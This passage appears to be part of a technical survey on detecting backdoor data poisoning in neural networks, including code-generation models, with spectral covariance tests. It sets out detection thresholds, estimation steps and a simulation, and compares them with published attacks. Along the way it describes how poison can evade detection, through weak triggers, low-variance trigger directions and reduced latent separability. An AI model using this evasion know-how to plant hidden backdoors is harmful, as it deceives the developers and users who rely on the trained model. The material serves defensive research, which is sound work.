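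In *Fundamental limits of low-rank matrix estimation*, Miolane (2017) studies a matrix made of one column times one row, plus noise, which is also the form of a poisoned dataset. He proves a formula for the smallest error any method can achieve in recovering the signal. When the entries of the column and the row take two values equally often, the limit for recovery equals the spectral threshold. In his example with unequal frequencies, the limit is strictly lower, so at some signal strengths recovery is possible but PCA recovers nothing. However, that example assumes that the entries of both the column and the row take only two values. This is true of the labels in a poisoned dataset, but a defender can't assume it of the coordinates of Δ.

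Montanari and Wu (2022), in *Fundamental Limits of Low-Rank Matrix Estimation with Diverging Aspect Ratios*, write a mixture of two unequal groups in exactly this form and study what happens when d and n differ greatly. If d is much larger than n, recovering the labels becomes equivalent to recovering them from a symmetric matrix of noisy label products, which is closely related to the network problem. If n is much larger than d and the poison fraction stays fixed, the labels affect how well one can recover the direction only through their variance, so having one rare group hardly helps.

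Between these extremes, one can apply the expansion of Lesieur and colleagues to two unequal groups with a shift in a random direction. Let q be the accuracy of the current label estimates, from 0 for guessing to 1 for perfect. At the spectral threshold, one round of the best fast algorithm changes a small q to about

q + (κ²/2 − 1 − √(n/d))q²,

where κ is the skewness of the labels and κ² = 1/(ε(1−ε)) − 4. If the bracket is negative, the best achievable accuracy rises smoothly from zero at the threshold. If it is positive, the accuracy jumps, and partial recovery is already possible in principle somewhat below the threshold. The bracket is positive when

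1/(ε(1−ε)) > 6 + 2√(n/d).

This calculation is no more rigorous than the original, but it agrees with the results in both limits. It gives a critical share of 21% when d is much larger than n, as in the network problem, and the share shrinks towards zero when n is much larger than d.

| Dataset | Poison fraction below which a gap opens |
|---|---|
| d much larger than n | 21% |
| d = n | 15% |
| Bird class, n = 5,500 and d = 1,000 | 10% |
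| n = 1,000,000 and d = 4,096 | 2.8% |

The 9% poison in the bird class is only just inside the region with a gap, so even the best method would probably gain little there. At 250 poisons in a million, or 0.025%, the poison is far inside that region, which is consistent with the large gain from exhaustive search.

These results on unequal groups concern recovery. A method that assigns points to groups better than chance will usually also reveal that there are two groups, but detection may still be possible where recovery is provably impossible.

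### What fast algorithms can reach

Recent theory suggests that, when the groups are equally large, there may be no algorithm that can exploit the information below the threshold without trying every group.

Even, Giraud and Verzelen (2024), in *Computation-information gap in high-dimensional clustering*, consider K groups of similar size and at least as many dimensions as points. Up to constant factors, the best known fast methods recover the groups when the squared separation exceeds the smaller of

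σ²√(dK²/n) and σ²√(d log n).

Each group holds a share of about 1/K, so replacing 1/K with ε turns the first expression into σ²√(d/n)/ε, the BBP threshold for rare poison. The second has the same form as the condition for unusually long vectors, and hierarchical clustering, which achieves it, also uses distances between single points. The best known fast methods are therefore limited by the same trade-off as the spectral test and the length test.

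They then show that a large class of algorithms, polynomials in the entries of the data with degree only slightly above log n, cannot do much better. Many practical methods, including spectral ones, are close to such polynomials. If the squared separation is smaller than both expressions by a sufficient power of log n, these polynomials are hardly better than a constant guess at predicting whether two points share a group. Exhaustive search needs a squared separation of only about σ²√(dK log K/n), or σ² log K if that is larger. This matches the scale of the search over all groups of k = n/K points.

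*Computational Lower Bounds in Latent Models* (Even, Giraud and Verzelen, 2025) extends the lower bound to datasets with more points than dimensions, as a defender usually has. The limit again follows the BBP threshold in a wide range of cases, but not all. With only two equal groups, there is no gap between the limits of fast algorithms and exhaustive search. If n exceeds a sufficiently high power of d and K, a fast algorithm that uses higher-order moments of the data nearly reaches the limit of exhaustive search.

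These lower bounds prove failure only for low-degree polynomials, though they are evidence about fast algorithms in general. They also concern recovery among groups of similar size, while a defender typically wants to detect one rare group beside a large one. They assume the algorithm has only the data, so they don't limit a defender who also has a trusted clean mean. Unequal noise makes the defender's task harder. Both papers cite separate evidence that an unknown covariance creates a further gap between fast algorithms and exhaustive search.

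For 250 poisons among a million points with d = 4,096, exhaustive search would detect the poison once the separation reaches about 7 standard deviations. At a separation of 10, the data therefore contain enough information to detect it, but neither the top eigenvalue nor the vector lengths would reveal it.

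## Measuring the quantities and checking a dataset

To apply the threshold to a real dataset, a defender can count n and d, estimate σ² from the eigenvalues and measure ‖Δ‖ by planting a known poison. The poison fraction ε is unknown, so the defender picks the smallest value that would matter and checks whether the test could detect it.

### Choosing the layer and counting n and d

The usual choice is the penultimate layer, whose output feeds the final classifier. It worked best in *Defending the Edge* (2025), a paper on a defence for federated learning, in which many participants jointly train one model. After the defence, the backdoor's success rate was 1.35% with this layer and 10.63% with a middle layer. It was 92.84% when the defence used an early, a middle and the penultimate layer joined together. The paper attributes this to the extra dimensions diluting the signal, which fits the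 role of d in the threshold.

The penultimate layer is not always the best one to check. In *FLARE* (2024), plots of 2,000 examples showed two variants of the BadNets attack separating from clean data in shallow and middle layers, but for one of them the separation faded in deeper layers. A variant of WaNet, an attack that slightly warps the image, showed no clear separation in most layers.

A defender can compare layers using the planted poison described below, and should choose one before looking at the suspect data. If the tests were independent, testing twenty layers, each with a 5% false-alarm rate, would produce at least one alarm on clean data 64% of the time.

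The next step is to split the data by label and subtract each label's mean, as in *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection*. Many networks output only non-negative numbers, which puts the mean far from zero, so without centring the top eigenvector may point towards the mean. In *Fast estimation of Gaussian mixture components via centering and singular value thresholding*, Qing (2026) constructs simple examples in which counting groups from the singular values fails unless the data is centred first.

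The sample size n is the number of distinct examples, and the dimension d is the number of coordinates, excluding dead ones, which have the same value for every example. Each dead coordinate adds an eigenvalue of zero. If more than half of the coordinates are dead, the median eigenvalue is zero and the estimate of σ² below fails.

### Estimating the noise variance

The top eigenvalue is the quantity under test, so it can't also serve as the estimate of the noise level. The average eigenvalue is safer but still sensitive to large values. If 499 eigenvalues are about 1 and one is 500, the average is about 2. The median stays at about 1, because a few spikes barely change the ranks of the other eigenvalues.

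Gavish and Donoho (2013), in *The Optimal Hard Threshold for Singular Values is 4/sqrt(3)*, estimate σ from the median singular value. In terms of eigenvalues, the estimate is

σ² ≈ (median sample eigenvalue) / m(γ),

where m(γ) is the median of the Marchenko–Pastur distribution for σ² = 1. *Multidimensional Scaling of Noisy High Dimensional Data* (2018) contains a proof that this version converges to the true variance in large samples.

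m(γ) has no simple exact formula, but Gavish and Donoho's published tables imply values of 0.97 at γ = 0.1, 0.83 at γ = 0.5 and 0.65 at γ = 1. For γ up to 1, 1 − γ/3 matches these values to within about 2%. If d is larger than n, one takes the median of only the nonzero eigenvalues, multiplies it by n/d and uses m(n/d) in place of m(γ).

This estimate assumes equal noise in all directions. *ScreeNOT* (2020) handles correlated noise of unknown shape. It removes the largest singular values, which may contain signal, and uses the values just below them to fill in the upper end of the noise distribution.

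### Measuring the mean shift

To measure ‖Δ‖, the defender needs a trusted dataset similar to the suspect one.

1. Plant a poison with a known trigger in a copy of the trusted data, at the chosen fraction ε.
2. Train a network on this copy in exactly the same way as on the suspect data.
3. Extract the representations of the target class and compute the means of the clean and the poisoned examples.
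4. Estimate ‖Δ‖² from the difference between these means, and σ² from the eigenvalues.
5. Compute s = ε(1−ε)‖Δ‖²/σ² and compare it with √γ.

Training another network on the unpoisoned copy shows how the test behaves on data without poison. *Provably effective detection of effective data poisoning attacks* (2025) describes a different test based on the same comparison between a training set known to be clean and a copy poisoned at a chosen rate.

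Step 4 needs a correction, because sampling error in the two means inflates the squared distance by

dσ²(1/k + 1/(n−k))

on average. With n = 1,000, d = 500, σ = 1 and 50 poisoned points, this adds 10.5. A true ‖Δ‖² of 8 would come out at about 18.5, which is above the detection threshold of 14.9 for this dataset, although the poison is invisible. The defender can subtract the expected error. Alternatively, one can split each group in half, compute the difference between the means separately in each half, and take the dot product of the two differences. Their sampling errors are independent and so cancel on average.

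Projecting the clean points onto the estimated direction of Δ tests the assumption of equal noise in the direction that matters most. The assumption fails there if the variance of the projected points is far from σ².

The training method has to be the same for the trusted and suspect data. Otherwise the defender would use the wrong values of ‖Δ‖ and σ², which both depend on the method. *Reliable Poisoned Sample Detection against Backdoor Attacks Enhanced by Sharpness Aware Minimization* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) compared ordinary training with sharpness-aware minimization, which looks for weights whose loss stays low when they change slightly. Under sharpness-aware minimization, the neurons most sensitive to the trigger responded to it more strongly, but the clean representations also varied more within each class.

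### Why a new poison fraction needs a new measurement

‖Δ‖ depends on ε, although the two appear as independent quantities in the formula for the spike. This is because the network learns to recognise the trigger from the poisoned examples, and ε determines how many there are. *SCRUB-FL* describes how the representations of poisoned examples align with one another as the model learns to associate the trigger with the target label. With too few poisoned examples, the model may never learn this association.

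Zhang and colleagues trained networks with 0.5%, 1% and 5% poison, using several attacks, and measured how much adding the trigger to an image changed the two most responsive neurons. The size of this change correlated at 0.71 with the performance of several detection methods. When they lowered the poison rate from 5% to 1% and halved the strength of a blended trigger, the average detection AUC fell from about 0.98 to about 0.7, where 1 means perfect ranking of poisoned above clean examples and 0.5 means guessing. Their measure is related to ‖Δ‖ but can't replace it, because it compares an image with its own triggered version instead of with the clean members of the target class.

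Suppose a defender measures ‖Δ‖² = 30 at ε = 5%, with n = 1,000, d = 500 and σ = 1. The spike is then twice the threshold. At ε = 2.5%, the same ‖Δ‖² would give a spike 3% above the threshold. But if the weaker training signal also reduces the separation ‖Δ‖ by a fifth, ‖Δ‖² falls to 19.2 and the spike is a third below the threshold. Extrapolating from the first measurement would then wrongly predict a spike above the threshold. Conversely, a measurement at a fraction too small to install the backdoor would understate the separation at a larger fraction.

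### A simulation with known answers

Before testing real data, it helps to check the code on artificial data for which the theory predicts the result.

1. Draw a table of 1,000 rows and 500 columns of independent normal numbers with mean 0 and variance 1. Each row is an example.
2. Choose a value of ‖Δ‖² from the table below and add its square root to the first coordinate of the first 50 rows. This makes ε exactly 5%. The choice of coordinate doesn't matter, because the noise is the same in every direction.
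3. Subtract the mean of each column.
4. Compute the singular values, square them and divide by 1,000 to get the eigenvalues.

Here γ = 0.5, so the threshold is s = 0.707, or ‖Δ‖² ≈ 14.9.

| ‖Δ‖² | Amount added to the first coordinate | Spike s | Predicted top eigenvalue | cos²θ between top eigenvector and Δ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 2.91 (noise edge) | – |
| 8 | 2.83 | 0.38 | 2.91 (noise edge) | 0 |
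| 30 | 5.48 | 1.43 | 3.28 | 0.56 |

The median eigenvalue should be close to 0.83 in all three cases. In the last, only one eigenvalue should lie clearly above the edge.

Individual runs will differ slightly from these limits. With pure noise, the top eigenvalue follows the Tracy–Widom distribution, which for a dataset of this size gives a mean of about 2.88 and a standard deviation of 0.03, so a typical clean run falls just below the edge. For ‖Δ‖² = 30, the formula that Sakuma and Valeau quote for Gaussian data gives a standard deviation of 0.09 around 3.28. With exactly 50 poisoned rows, the standard deviation should be a little smaller, about 0.08, because the size of the spike is fixed. If each row is poisoned independently with probability 5%, the number of poisoned rows varies between runs, and the standard deviation doubles to about 0.16.

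### When clean data raise the alarm

**Large eigenvalues in clean data.** Real representations rarely have equal variance in all directions. *Spectrum Is Not Enough* examines three layers of small networks trained on five unpoisoned image datasets. The second-largest eigenvalue was between 5.3 and 73 times the noise edge calculated from the bulk of the spectrum. The samples mixed all the labels, so differences between classes probably account for part of the excess. On artificial data with a planted spike, the same calculation was accurate to about 1%.

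When this problem occurs, several eigenvalues lie above the edge, whereas a single trigger should add only one. A large gap between the first and second eigenvalues isn't enough to show that a trigger is present, because their ratio ranged from 1.13 to 25.5 in these clean networks. Uneven noise also raises the detection threshold. In simulations with four points per dimension, the spike had to be about half the clean variance when the noise was equal in all directions, and about 2.2 times the largest clean variance when the clean variances followed a power law.

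In such data, the formula for the noise edge is of little use, and the defender needs to compare against real clean data. The best comparison is a trusted class of the same size, from a network trained in the same way. The defender can also compare the classes with one another. *SCR* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) starts with 30 trusted images per class and approximates each suspect representation by a weighted average of the trusted ones. It then looks for a shift common to many of the remainders left over from this approximation. Clean classes have such shifts too, so the method examines individual images only in classes whose shift is far larger than the median across classes.

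When Yang and colleagues left out this comparison, the average false-positive rate rose from at most 2% to between 47% and 63%, depending on the dataset. With it, the method flagged no classes in the unpoisoned datasets. The comparison assumes that the attacker targets a single label, because no class would stand out if the attack affected all of them.

**Heavy tails.** A few unusually long vectors can create a large eigenvalue without any common shift. A single example is enough if its squared length is more than 1 + √(n/d) times the typical value. In the simulation, that threshold corresponds to only 1.55 times the typical length.

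The defender can check for this by projecting the points onto the top eigenvector and computing each point's share of the sum of squares. In the simulation with ‖Δ‖² = 30, no single poisoned point should contribute more than about 2%. If one or two points supply most of the total, removing them will bring the eigenvalue back to the edge. A handful of poisoned points with a very large shift would look the same, so the defender should inspect these examples before discarding them.

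Near-duplicate examples, such as successive frames of a video, are correlated, so they carry less independent information than their number suggests. If the 1,000 rows of the simulation were 500 examples repeated twice, the true aspect ratio would be 1 and the noise edge would be 4. The estimate of σ² would also be wrong, because dividing the median eigenvalue of 0.65 by m(0.5) gives σ² ≈ 0.79. The predicted edge would then be 2.3, and there would be a strong false alarm because clean data would have eigenvalues up to about 4.

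In this case, the whole distribution of eigenvalues is too wide, with many above the predicted upper edge of the noise range and others below the predicted lower edge. Removing near-duplicates and repeating the calculation should correct both. A group of similar frames can also have a shifted mean, which produces a single spike that is real but harmless. Only looking at the examples can distinguish such a spike from one caused by poison.

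### Detection close to the threshold

In the example from *Spectrum Is Not Enough*, with d = 784 and n = 4,096, a detector with a safety margin needed a spike of 0.96 noise units instead of the theoretical 0.44. (The paper states these values as amplitudes a of about 0.7 and 0.551, where the spike in noise units is a²/(1−a²).)

The limiting formula shows why requiring a margin above the noise edge means the spike must be much larger here. At a spike of 0.56, the predicted top eigenvalue is only 1.3% above the edge, while at 0.96 it is 14% above. When the dimension grew with the ratio d/n fixed, the measured detection threshold approached the theoretical one. The fluctuations of the top noise eigenvalue shrink like n^(−2/3), so making both d and n eight times as large reduces them to a quarter.

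The amount lost depends on the cutoff. The next table shows the loss under three published or standard rules in the simulation with n = 1,000, d = 500 and ε = 5%.

| Cutoff for the top eigenvalue | Value | ‖Δ‖² at which the predicted eigenvalue reaches it |
|---|---|---|
| 1% false alarms, Tracy–Widom distribution | 2.96 | 19 |
| Qing's margin | 3.71 | 41 |
| Gavish and Donoho's denoising threshold | 3.91 | 46 |

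Qing's cutoff for the singular values is the noise edge, √d + √n, plus log n. In large samples, this guarantees that noise won't be mistaken for an extra group, but at this size it would miss the poison with ‖Δ‖² = 30. Gavish and Donoho's threshold would miss it too. They designed it for reconstructing a signal, and a component just above the noise edge has such an inaccurate direction that including it makes the reconstruction worse. A cutoff based on the Tracy–Widom distribution is better for deciding whether a poisoned group exists, provided the noise is close to equal in all directions.

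### What a negative result rules out

If the top eigenvalue stays below the cutoff, the defender can put an upper limit on the spike. In the simulated setting, a cutoff of 2.96 would catch about 98% of datasets with 5% poison and ‖Δ‖² = 25, so a negative result is good evidence against 50 poisoned points with a common shift of five standard deviations or more. But the result limits only the product ε(1−ε)‖Δ‖², here to about 1.2, so ten poisoned points could still lie nearly 11 standard deviations from the clean mean.

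To turn this into a limit on the number of poisoned examples, the defender needs ‖Δ‖ from the planted test. Suppose the test detects a planted trigger in nearly every training run at ε = 5%, but rarely at 1%. A negative result on the suspect data is then evidence against a similar attack at 5%, but provides little information about one at 1%. If the test also misses the planted trigger at 5%, a negative result is not evidence against an attack at either rate.

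These limits apply to attacks like the planted one. An attack that uses several triggers, or that shifts the poisoned group in a direction where clean data vary little, may go undetected at the same ε. The test network may also fail to learn a backdoor that another network would learn from the same data. A lower learning rate can raise the number of poisons an attack needs, so a defender who trains the test network at a low rate could find nothing in a dataset that would give someone else a backdoored model.

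## How the prediction compares with backdoor experiments

The threshold is useful to a defender only if attacks that work also produce a visible spike. Published experiments provide only indirect evidence on whether they do, because they report how often a backdoor worked and how many poisoned examples a defence removed, but almost never the separation ‖Δ‖ or the noise variance σ². Removing poisoned examples also requires identifying individual points, which is harder than detecting that a poisoned group exists.

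### Early results on images

Tran and colleagues tested 18 backdoors on CIFAR-10, using single pixels and small X and L shapes as triggers. They tried each backdoor with 250 and with 500 poisoned images added to the 5,000 clean images of the target class, so ε was 1/21 or 1/11. One round of removal left between 0 and 57 of the 250 poisoned images, and between 0 and 7 of the 500.

The weaker attacks left more poison behind. With 250 poisoned images, twelve of the backdoors worked at least 95% of the time, and at most one poisoned image survived in each case. The other six worked between 74% and 90% of the time, and between 1 and 57 poisoned images survived. This pattern would arise if a network that relies more on the trigger also places the poisoned group farther from the clean one. Even 57 remaining poisoned images were too few to reinstall the backdoor. After retraining, the network misclassified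 2.0% of the marked images, compared with 1.2% for a network trained on clean data.

Tran and colleagues also tested a more varied clean class. They merged cats and dogs into one class, "pets", and poisoned it with marked images of cars. The difference between cats and dogs adds variance, but their method still removed every poisoned image in all eight runs.

The test still failed on raw pixels even without the random flips and shifts that normally move the trigger during training. An attack can therefore work even when its spike in the inputs is too small to detect. The poor performance of vector lengths also fits the earlier comparison of tests, which predicts that among 5,500 points with equal noise, lengths should outperform the top eigenvalue only when fewer than about 13 points are poisoned.

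### Backdoors that worked but escaped the spectral test

Hayase and colleagues found a range of numbers of poisoned images for which a backdoor worked and the plain spectral defence missed it. They put a coloured pixel on photographs of trucks, labelled them "deer" and added them to 5,000 clean photographs of deer. Each representation had 4,096 coordinates. The last column of the table gives the BBP threshold for these dimensions, assuming equal noise in all directions.

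| Poisoned images | Attack success, no defence | After the plain spectral defence | After SPECTRE | Smallest visible separation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 125 | 63% | 83% | 0% | 6.1σ |
| 250 | 89% | 88% | 0.1% | 4.4σ |
| 500 | 94% | 0.4% | 0% | 3.2σ |

With 125 poisoned images, the plain defence made the attack stronger because it discarded clean deer images and kept the poisoned ones. Across a wider range of counts, the attack stopped working when the number of poisoned images fell to around 64. The plain defence failed with 64 to 256 poisoned images and succeeded with 512 or more.

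Hayase and colleagues attribute this gap to the unequal variances of the clean data, which can turn the top eigenvector away from Δ. They do not attribute it to sampling noise, even though the gap looks like a detection threshold.

SPECTRE's ablation experiments, which switch off parts of the method, support this explanation. With 125 poisoned images, SPECTRE found none of them without rescaling the data to equalise the clean variances, 51 when it rescaled using the ordinary covariance, and 124 when it used a covariance estimate that tolerates outliers. The sample was equally noisy each time. SPECTRE also searched only the leading directions of the poisoned data, at most about 100 of 4,096. If sampling noise had hidden Δ, those directions would have contained very little of Δ.

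A rough calculation supports this. Hayase and colleagues plot representation lengths of about 40 to 100, so the average variance per coordinate is at most about 100²/4,096 ≈ 2.4. If the noise were equal in all directions, the BBP threshold for 125 poisoned images would be a separation of about 10. In the same kind of network, the two backdoors for which Tran and colleagues published enough figures had separations of about 68 and 81 with 500 poisoned images. Even one-sixth of either separation would exceed the threshold.

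If the separation in those two backdoors stayed the same with only 250 poisoned images, the spike would be 210 for the airplanes labelled "bird", compared with a largest variance of 285 among the clean birds. For the cars labelled "cat", it would be 296, compared with 207 among the clean cats. The poison should therefore dominate the top eigenvector among the cats but not clearly among the birds, even after allowing for variation within the groups. The removal experiments with 250 poisoned images, which appear to use the same two backdoors, left 24 poisoned cars and 57 poisoned airplanes in the data.

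The gap in the SPECTRE experiments is evidence about unequal variances, and it neither confirms nor refutes the BBP formula. The gap also depends on the attack. When Hayase and colleagues used a faint periodic pattern as the trigger, the plain defence failed even with 500 poisoned images, leaving attack success at 98%. SPECTRE cut it to 0.4%. In another attack, the poisoned images were real pictures of deer, altered to make them hard to classify and marked in the corners. With 62 of them, 1.2% of the class, the backdoor worked 86% of the time. The plain defence removed none of the 62, while SPECTRE removed them all.

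In these experiments, poison strong enough to work was also detectable once the test accounted for the covariance of the clean data. However, SPECTRE was given the number of poisoned images to look for. It also identified the target class correctly for every attack that succeeded more than a third of the time, but it did so by choosing the most suspicious of ten classes. A defender who doesn't know whether any class is poisoned also needs a cutoff with a known false alarm rate.

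### Code models, with and without a trigger

Results on code models seem to contradict the prediction that more poison is easier to see. *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* tests three kinds of trigger, all of which worked every time without a defence, even at 1% poison. The spectral defence in its usual configuration, with ten eigenvectors, eliminated all three attacks at 1%. At 10%, two still worked every time despite the defence, and the third worked 39% of the time.

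The removal step can explain this reversal. The experiments discarded 10% or 15% of the data, which is at least ten times the number of poisoned examples when 1% of the data is poisoned, but at most one and a half times when 10% is poisoned. Since 1% is enough for a working backdoor, a defence against 10% poison has to remove roughly nine in ten poisoned examples. A large spike can make the group detectable without making removal this accurate.

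The best number of eigenvectors for the defence to use fits the prediction more closely. At 1% poison, attack success after the defence averaged 98% with one to three eigenvectors and 11% with ten or more. This would happen if the spike was small and several directions of ordinary variation ranked above it. At 5% and 10%, fewer eigenvectors did slightly better, but the difference was within the margin of error.

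In *Detecting Stealthy Data Poisoning Attacks in AI Code Generators*, Improta (2025) tested an attack without a trigger on models that turn a written description of a task into Python code. The attacker keeps the description but replaces the secure code with an insecure version that does the same job. Improta fine-tuned three models on 1,200 examples, up to 20% of them poisoned, and applied the spectral test to the output of the encoder, the part of the model that reads the description.

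The spectral test did poorly. Its F1 score combines precision (the share of flagged examples that are poisoned) with recall (the share of poisoned examples that it flags), and a perfect score is 1. At a 20% poison rate, the score was 0.34 for CodeT5+, 0.17 for AST-T5 and 0.02 for CodeBERT. The 0.34 was the test's best result at any poison rate.

For CodeT5+, the published precision and recall imply that the test flagged about a tenth of the examples. At 20% poison, flagging a tenth at random would give an F1 score of 0.13, and flagging only poisoned examples would give 0.67. The CodeT5+ representations therefore contained some information about the poison, while the AST-T5 representations contained very little. For CodeBERT, the poisoning rate was lower among the flagged examples than in the whole dataset.

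A small mean shift is a natural explanation. The encoder reads only the description, so it has no trigger to amplify. If an attacker chose the descriptions at random and the network did not memorise them individually, the mean shift Δ would be zero, and no amount of poison would produce a spike. With 768 coordinates, a common width for models of this size, and equal noise in all directions, 240 poisoned examples out of 1,200 would become visible at a separation of 2.2 standard deviations. Improta did not measure the separation, so unequal variances could also be responsible.

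The poison was easier to find in the code, which the attacker had changed. Semgrep, a program that searches source code for insecure patterns, scored 0.70 at 20% poison. The study shows that the poison was hard to detect, but it doesn't report how often the poisoned models wrote insecure code, so it doesn't show whether the poison worked.

Attacks with a trigger can also be hard to detect. *Revisiting the Assumption of Latent Separability for Backdoor Defenses* (Qi, Xie and colleagues, 2022) showed that an attacker can reduce the separation between poisoned and clean representations while the backdoor still works.

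### Attack success and visibility in a linear model

A linear model allows a direct comparison, because one formula gives the attack's success and another gives the spike. Granziol and Flynn study linear regression on Gaussian data with variance 1 in every direction and labels of 1 or −1 that are unrelated to the data. The attacker adds a trigger of length α to a fraction ε of the points and labels them 1. With more points than dimensions and no regularisation, the model's average output on new inputs with the trigger is

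εα²/(1 + εα²).

(The paper's formula has an extra factor of 2, but the average cannot exceed 1 because every poisoned point has label 1.) The trigger is the mean shift here, so when poisoned points are rare, εα² is also the size of the spike in noise units.

The output varies from one input to the next because the model has also fitted the noise in its training labels. When poison is rare, its standard deviation is about √(γ/(1−γ)), where γ = d/n. The attack succeeds when the output is positive. If n is much larger than d, the average output divided by its standard deviation is approximately εα²/√γ. This is R, the ratio of the spike to the BBP threshold, and the success rate is the probability that a standard normal variable is below R. This last step and the table are new calculations from the paper's formulas.

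| R | Attack success, n much larger than d | Attack success, 5.5 points per dimension |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (no poison) | 50% | 50% |
| 0.5 | 69% | 65% |
| 1 (BBP threshold) | 84% | 74% |
| 2 | 98% | 84% |
| 5 | over 99.9% | 93% |

An attack below the threshold can therefore change many predictions, but a reliable attack in this model produces a visible spike. The success rate and the spike depend on the same product because the same sampling noise obscures the trigger in both the regression and the spectral test.

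Unlike in real attacks, the clean labels in the model are random, so half of the inputs count as successes without any poison, and no genuine evidence about the label counteracts the trigger. The model also can't learn new features, as deep networks can. The CIFAR-10 backdoors worked even though the test found no usable signal in the raw pixels, so the link between success and visibility does not hold for a deep network's inputs. It might hold for the representations in a late layer, because the network's final step is linear in them, but these experiments did not test that.

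### The trigger strength with the largest effect

Flynn and colleagues include real differences between the classes by giving clean points with label y = ±1 the mean yμ. The attacker takes a fraction φ of the whole training set from the class labelled −1, adds a trigger of strength α in a direction perpendicular to μ, and changes the labels to 1. The classifier's learned weight on the trigger direction peaks at a finite α.

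Their formula for this peak gives the earlier estimate of a spike of at least about one noise unit. The derivation below, which is not in their paper, assumes Gaussian data with variance 1 in every direction, a linear classifier trained with squared error, and large n and d in a fixed ratio. λ is the regularisation strength, and τ is a positive number that accounts for the finite sample.

1. At the peak, the formula of Flynn and colleagues becomes

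 φα² = [(λ+τ)/τ] · [λ + τ + τ‖μ‖²] / [λ + τ + τ(1−φ)‖μ‖²].

2. The numerator of the last fraction is at least as large as its denominator, so φα² ≥ (λ+τ)/τ. This is 1 + λ/τ, which is at least 1.

3. The number τ satisfies 1/τ = 1 + γ/(λ+τ). Multiplying by λ+τ gives (λ+τ)/τ = λ + τ + γ, which is greater than γ.

4. Therefore φα² ≥ max(1, γ) ≥ √γ.

To compare this with the threshold, we multiply each data vector by its label. The clean points then have mean μ and the poisoned points have mean αv − μ, where v is the unit vector along the trigger. The squared distance between these means is α² + 4‖μ‖², so the spike is at least φ(1−φ)α². At the peak, this is at least (1−φ)max(1, γ).

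The trigger with the largest learned effect is thus at or above the BBP threshold, except for the factor 1−φ. At 5% poison, this factor matters only if d and n are within about 10% of each other. If a defender tests the target class separately, the factor doesn't matter for any φ up to about 13%, because the poison is more concentrated in that class.

An attacker doesn't need the largest possible effect, however. The peak is broad. At half the optimal strength, the learned effect is still 80% of its maximum, while the trigger's contribution to the spike falls to a quarter. For rare poison, a trigger that stays below the threshold can achieve at most a share

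2γ^(1/4) / (1 + γ^(1/2))

of the maximum effect at the same poison fraction. This is 85% with ten points per dimension, 57% with a hundred and 34% with a thousand. More data therefore costs a hidden attack some of its effect but doesn't rule it out. The attack's success rate can also peak at a weaker trigger than the learned effect does, because a stronger trigger leaves the classifier relying more on the genuine difference between the classes.

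Unequal variances weaken the result further. If the trigger and μ lie along different eigenvectors of the clean covariance, and the clean variance along the trigger is v₀, the same steps give φα² ≥ v₀. When poison is rare, the optimal trigger at least doubles the variance in its own direction, but the top eigenvalue stays the same if other directions have a hundred times that variance. An attacker has reason to choose a low-variance direction because triggers do the most damage there.

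Rescaling the data so that the clean variance is 1 in every direction restores a spike of at least 1−φ. When poison is rare, this spike is above the threshold unless d is close to or larger than n. SPECTRE attempts this rescaling but must estimate the clean variances from poisoned data.

Flynn and colleagues did not measure the covariance of the representations in their ResNet-18 network, so it is still untested whether its most effective trigger would be visible there.

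### Effective poison that barely changes the curvature

Granziol (2026), in *Safety-Efficacy Trade Off*, proves that some poison stays fully effective while its spectral signature vanishes from the Hessian of the loss with respect to the input. This seems to conflict with the covariance prediction, but the two results concern different matrices. The Hessian measures how sharply the loss curves as the input changes, whereas the covariance measures how the data spread out.

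The proof uses kernel regression, in which the prediction is a weighted sum of smooth bumps of width ℓ, one centred on each training point. A tight cluster of poisoned points produces one tall bump. If an input with the trigger lies at a distance r from the centre of the cluster, the spike in the curvature is

(r²/ℓ⁴) × (change in the prediction)².

As r shrinks to zero, the input approaches the top of the bump. The change in the prediction is largest there, but the slope is zero, so the spike disappears. In a linear model, the slope is the same everywhere, and the curvature increases with the attack's effect. Granziol keeps only the part of the curvature that comes from the squared slope. The rest is proportional to the prediction error, so it is small if the prediction matches the label used in the loss.

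The distance r separates the triggered input from the poisoned training points, while ‖Δ‖ separates the poisoned points from the clean ones. A small r does not limit ‖Δ‖, and a tight cluster can be very easy to see in the covariance. With equal noise in all directions, k exact copies of one typical point push the top eigenvalue past the noise edge once k exceeds 1 + √(n/d). With n = 5,000 points and d = 4,096 coordinates, three copies are enough. Granziol calls such attacks "provably invisible to spectral detection methods", but the proof covers tests of curvature, not the covariance test.

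Granziol also trained 110-layer networks on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, a similar collection with 100 classes. As the poison fraction rose, the attack usually became effective before the top eigenvector of the Hessian lined up with the trigger. One exception was a trigger that slightly warps the image. Although people find this trigger harder to notice, a grid pattern appeared in the eigenvector at a poison fraction of only 0.1%.

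In the same networks at 1% poison, the trigger moved the representations of images from the other nine classes close to the target class in the layer before the output. Their means were 1.1 to 1.8 units from the target mean with the trigger and 5.1 to 6.2 units without it. Granziol treats the poisoned images as near-copies of the target class.

For the covariance test, though, even 1.1 units may be a large separation. The clean target class has a total spread of 2.2 units across all coordinates. If 64 coordinates shared this spread equally, the standard deviation in each direction would be 2.2/√64 ≈ 0.28, and the poisoned group would lie about four standard deviations away. With 500 poisoned images among 5,500, the BBP threshold would be 1.1 standard deviations. The calculation shows that poisoned images can move most of the way to the target class and still be far enough from it to produce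 a visible spike, but it does not show that the test would succeed on real representations, which do not spread their variance equally.
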